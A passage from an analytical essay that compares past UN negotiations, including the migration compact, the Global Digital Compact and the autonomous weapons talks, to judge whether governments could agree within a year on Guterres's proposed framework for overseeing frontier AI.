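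Guterres completely missed the target he set in 2023. The result looks better than the one in 2021, when the parties agreed to little more than further meetings of the expert group. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. Campaigners were more critical. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International complained that governments had put off the problem for two more years.

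It is hard to tell how much the deadline contributed to even this modest progress. Armies were using more autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East during the same years, which would have alarmed governments without prompting from the UN.

The framework has one large advantage over the weapons treaty, because its supporters can take it to the General Assembly, where no government has a veto. A hundred votes would be enough there, though they were not enough in Geneva. Farge reported that some observers now want to move the weapons talks out of the CCW for that reason.

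### The Global Digital Compact and the AI bodies

The Global Digital Compact took three years to agree, even though it had nearly everything in its favour. Guterres proposed it in September 2021 in his report Our Common Agenda, and wanted leaders to agree on it, along with his other ideas, at a summit in 2023. In September 2022, before anyone had drafted the compact, the General Assembly scheduled the summit for 22 and 23 September 2024 instead, in resolution 76/307.

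They kept to the new date, probably because it was tied to a summit. Presidents and prime ministers were coming to New York, and their diplomats did not want to give them an unfinished text.

Sweden and Zambia led the talks and issued the first draft on 1 April 2024, less than six months before the Assembly adopted the final version. Most of the three years was therefore spent on deciding to negotiate and on consultations. Governments took a similar time, about five months, to get from a first draft to a final agreement on the AI bodies in 2025 and on the migration compact in 2018. A year is more than enough to negotiate a draft, but it may not be enough to include the decisions and consultations that come first.

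On the morning of the adoption vote, Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, to which the compact is attached. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African governments, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. A large majority can therefore protect a text from a few opponents, provided someone has organised that majority beforehand.

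Governments took another 11 months to settle the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica had begun leading the talks during that session of the Assembly, and governments finished two weeks before it ended. This suggests that even an informal deadline helps.

Another ten months passed before the first Dialogue, and the Assembly took more than half of that time to appoint the Panel's members. If governments approved an overseer for frontier AI on the last day of Guterres's year and moved at the same speed, the overseer would start work around September 2028.

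### The migration compact

The migration compact is the closest precedent for the Bridgetown call, because it began in one Secretary-General's last months and depended on the next to see it through. In April 2016, eight months before he left office, Ban proposed that governments negotiate a compact on safe and orderly migration. On 19 September they adopted the New York Declaration for Refugees and Migrants (resolution 71/1) and promised to start negotiating that year and to adopt the compact at a conference in 2018.

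When Guterres took over in January 2017, he inherited a task that already had a deadline. He was enthusiastic about it, having run the UN's refugee agency for ten years. In March 2017 he appointed Louise Arbour, a former UN human rights chief, to lead the UN's work on it, while Mexico and Switzerland ran the negotiations among governments.

The United States pulled out of talks on the Global Compact for Migration in December 2017, before there was a draft. Donald Trump's administration argued that the New York Declaration, which had started the talks, was inconsistent with American immigration policy. Other governments agreed on a text in July 2018 and adopted it in Marrakesh that December. The General Assembly endorsed it nine days later by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions.

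The migration compact is the best evidence that a UN agreement can survive both a change of Secretary-General and an American refusal, but it is weaker evidence that such an agreement would work for AI. Mexico can change how it treats migrants without American help, but it can test an unreleased American model only if the developer or the US government lets it. An AI framework without the United States would therefore lose much more of its value than the migration compact did.

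The compact also shows that a voluntary text can cause domestic political disputes. It created no legal duties, but Hungary withdrew within days after negotiators agreed on the wording, several other European governments followed, and the dispute broke up Belgium's ruling coalition. Gill's assurance that the AI framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation may therefore reassure fewer politicians than he hopes.

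Ban asked governments to adopt a separate refugee compact at the September 2016 summit, five months after he proposed it. They postponed it to 2018 and adopted it that December, 27 months later than he had asked.

### What Ban kept from Annan's agenda

Two requests that Kofi Annan, Ban's predecessor, made in his report In Larger Freedom had very different outcomes after he left office. The report came out on 21 March 2005, 21 months before his term ended. He asked leaders to embrace the responsibility to protect, the principle that every state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states should act through the UN if a state fails to do so. He also asked governments to conclude a general convention against terrorism by the end of the General Assembly session that closed in September 2006.

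Leaders responded to both requests in a single resolution (60/1) at a summit in September 2005. They endorsed the principle and stressed the need to make every effort to finish the convention within Annan's time limit.

Ban took up the responsibility to protect, which had no deadline. In 2008 he appointed a part-time special adviser on it, the American scholar Edward Luck. In January 2009 he published a plan for putting it into practice, and that September the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject. The principle has survived, but that doesn't mean it has succeeded, as governments have quarrelled about it ever since the Security Council invoked it over Libya in 2011.

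Leaders had accepted by consensus a resolution that set a date for the terrorism convention, and India had supplied a draft as early as 1996. Governments missed the date because they could not agree on whether the convention should exempt people fighting a foreign occupation, or on how it should treat the armed forces of states. Ban repeated the appeal after taking office, but governments still disagreed when he left.

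Ban could build on the responsibility to protect because leaders had already agreed on its wording. They could not agree on a definition of terrorism for the proposed convention, even with a deadline. Guterres's framework is more like the convention. Most governments can agree that humans should control AI, but they have not agreed on who may check a company's models, and setting a date will not make that question easier.

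### What the Bridgetown call has behind it

Each of these efforts relied on some combination of a resolution that set a date, governments willing to do the work, a staffed office, and a Secretary-General's personal attention. The table compares the efforts with the Bridgetown call as it stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Resolution with a date | Committed governments | Staffed office | Secretary-General |
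|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | None for a treaty | About 100 for binding rules, against the main military powers | UN disarmament office | Guterres throughout |
| Global Digital Compact | Yes, through the 2024 summit | Sweden and Zambia led | Technology envoy's office | Guterres throughout |
| Panel and Dialogue | No firm date | Spain and Costa Rica led | ODET | Guterres throughout |
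| Migration compact | Yes, 2018 | Mexico and Switzerland led | Arbour's team | Ban, then Guterres |
| Responsibility to protect | No | Most governments, after the 2005 summit | Part-time adviser from 2008 | Annan, then Ban |
| Terrorism convention | Yes, September 2006 | India supplied the draft | UN legal staff | Annan, then Ban |
| Bridgetown call | No | None publicly committed to the date | ODET, without a mandate to draft | Guterres until 31 December |

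Staffing does not explain the results, because every earlier effort had some staff. A Secretary-General's attention is not enough, since Guterres campaigned for the weapons treaty for more than three years. Setting a deadline in the resolution evidently helped both compacts, but not the terrorism convention.

The two compacts and the AI bodies each had two governments running the talks and a majority willing to proceed without every opponent's agreement. The framework could have both if Finland, Norway or another supporter offered to lead. Until a government does, the call depends on Guterres himself, the only supporter certain to leave.

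Ban was in a stronger position at the same point in his last year. He had his resolution by 19 September 2016. As far as is known, Guterres had not yet asked for the framework by name by the same date in 2026.

Some commentators put more weight on who is Secretary-General. Twelve days before the Bridgetown summit, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres was leaving at a critical moment for AI governance and that the choice of his successor would also be critical. The earlier handovers partly support this view. Ban chose to appoint Luck and Guterres chose to appoint Arbour, and less interested successors might have left both posts empty. But each was carrying out something governments had already endorsed. In these handovers, no new Secretary-General saved a predecessor's request that governments had not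 yet taken up.

### Whether governments could finish in a year

The record is discouraging for a fully negotiated framework. The migration compact took 27 months after governments promised to negotiate it, and they have not made that promise for the AI framework. The Global Digital Compact took 36 months from Guterres's first proposal. If the AI framework took as long, counting from the Bridgetown call, it would be finished in February 2029 on the first timeline or November 2029 on the second.

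Few commentators have published a judgement on the one-year date itself. An AFP report in The Express Tribune gives the bluntest assessment, calling international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That is a reasonable view of binding rules with inspectors, but it applies less well to a voluntary framework, and both countries have accepted UN texts on AI before.

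One of those texts is the best evidence that a year could be enough. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general, without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors. The United States, then under President Joe Biden, had drafted it, and negotiations took only three to four months. Among other things, governments encouraged one another to promote testing AI systems for risks before they go into use.

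A similar declaration on frontier AI could easily be ready by November 2027 if a large country wanted it, but it might repeat what governments said in 2024. To add anything, it would have to be more specific, for example by listing the dangers that every developer should test for or defining a serious incident. Drafters would already have much of the material. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argued in September that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks is "already in our hands". She wrote this before Guterres set his date, and governments have not necessarily agreed to follow the roadmap.

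Governments can also write a treaty quickly if they go ahead without the countries that object. On 23 December 2016, eight days before Ban left office, the General Assembly voted to convene negotiations on a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Less than seven months later, on 7 July 2017, governments adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. None of the nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined since. A framework for frontier AI without the United States and China could be agreed just as quickly but would have much the same weakness.

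Disasters also speed up negotiations. States adopted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and it included the main nuclear powers because they had all just seen what an unreported accident could do. A comparable AI incident in 2027 would make these timetables a poor guide. A sponsor with a draft on incident reporting ready could then move quickly.

Governments could therefore plausibly open talks or adopt a few pages of principles within the year. Without a serious shock, I don't expect them to agree by November 2027 on a framework that gives an independent overseer a mandate, staff and access to models. That would be much faster than anything comparable in these cases.

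Missing the date would not necessarily end the effort. Governments ignored Ban's date for the refugee compact but adopted the compact two years later, and the weapons talks now have until 2028. In both cases, governments replaced the date they were not going to meet with a new one. The terrorism convention is a warning because, after September 2006, governments kept discussing it year after year with no date.
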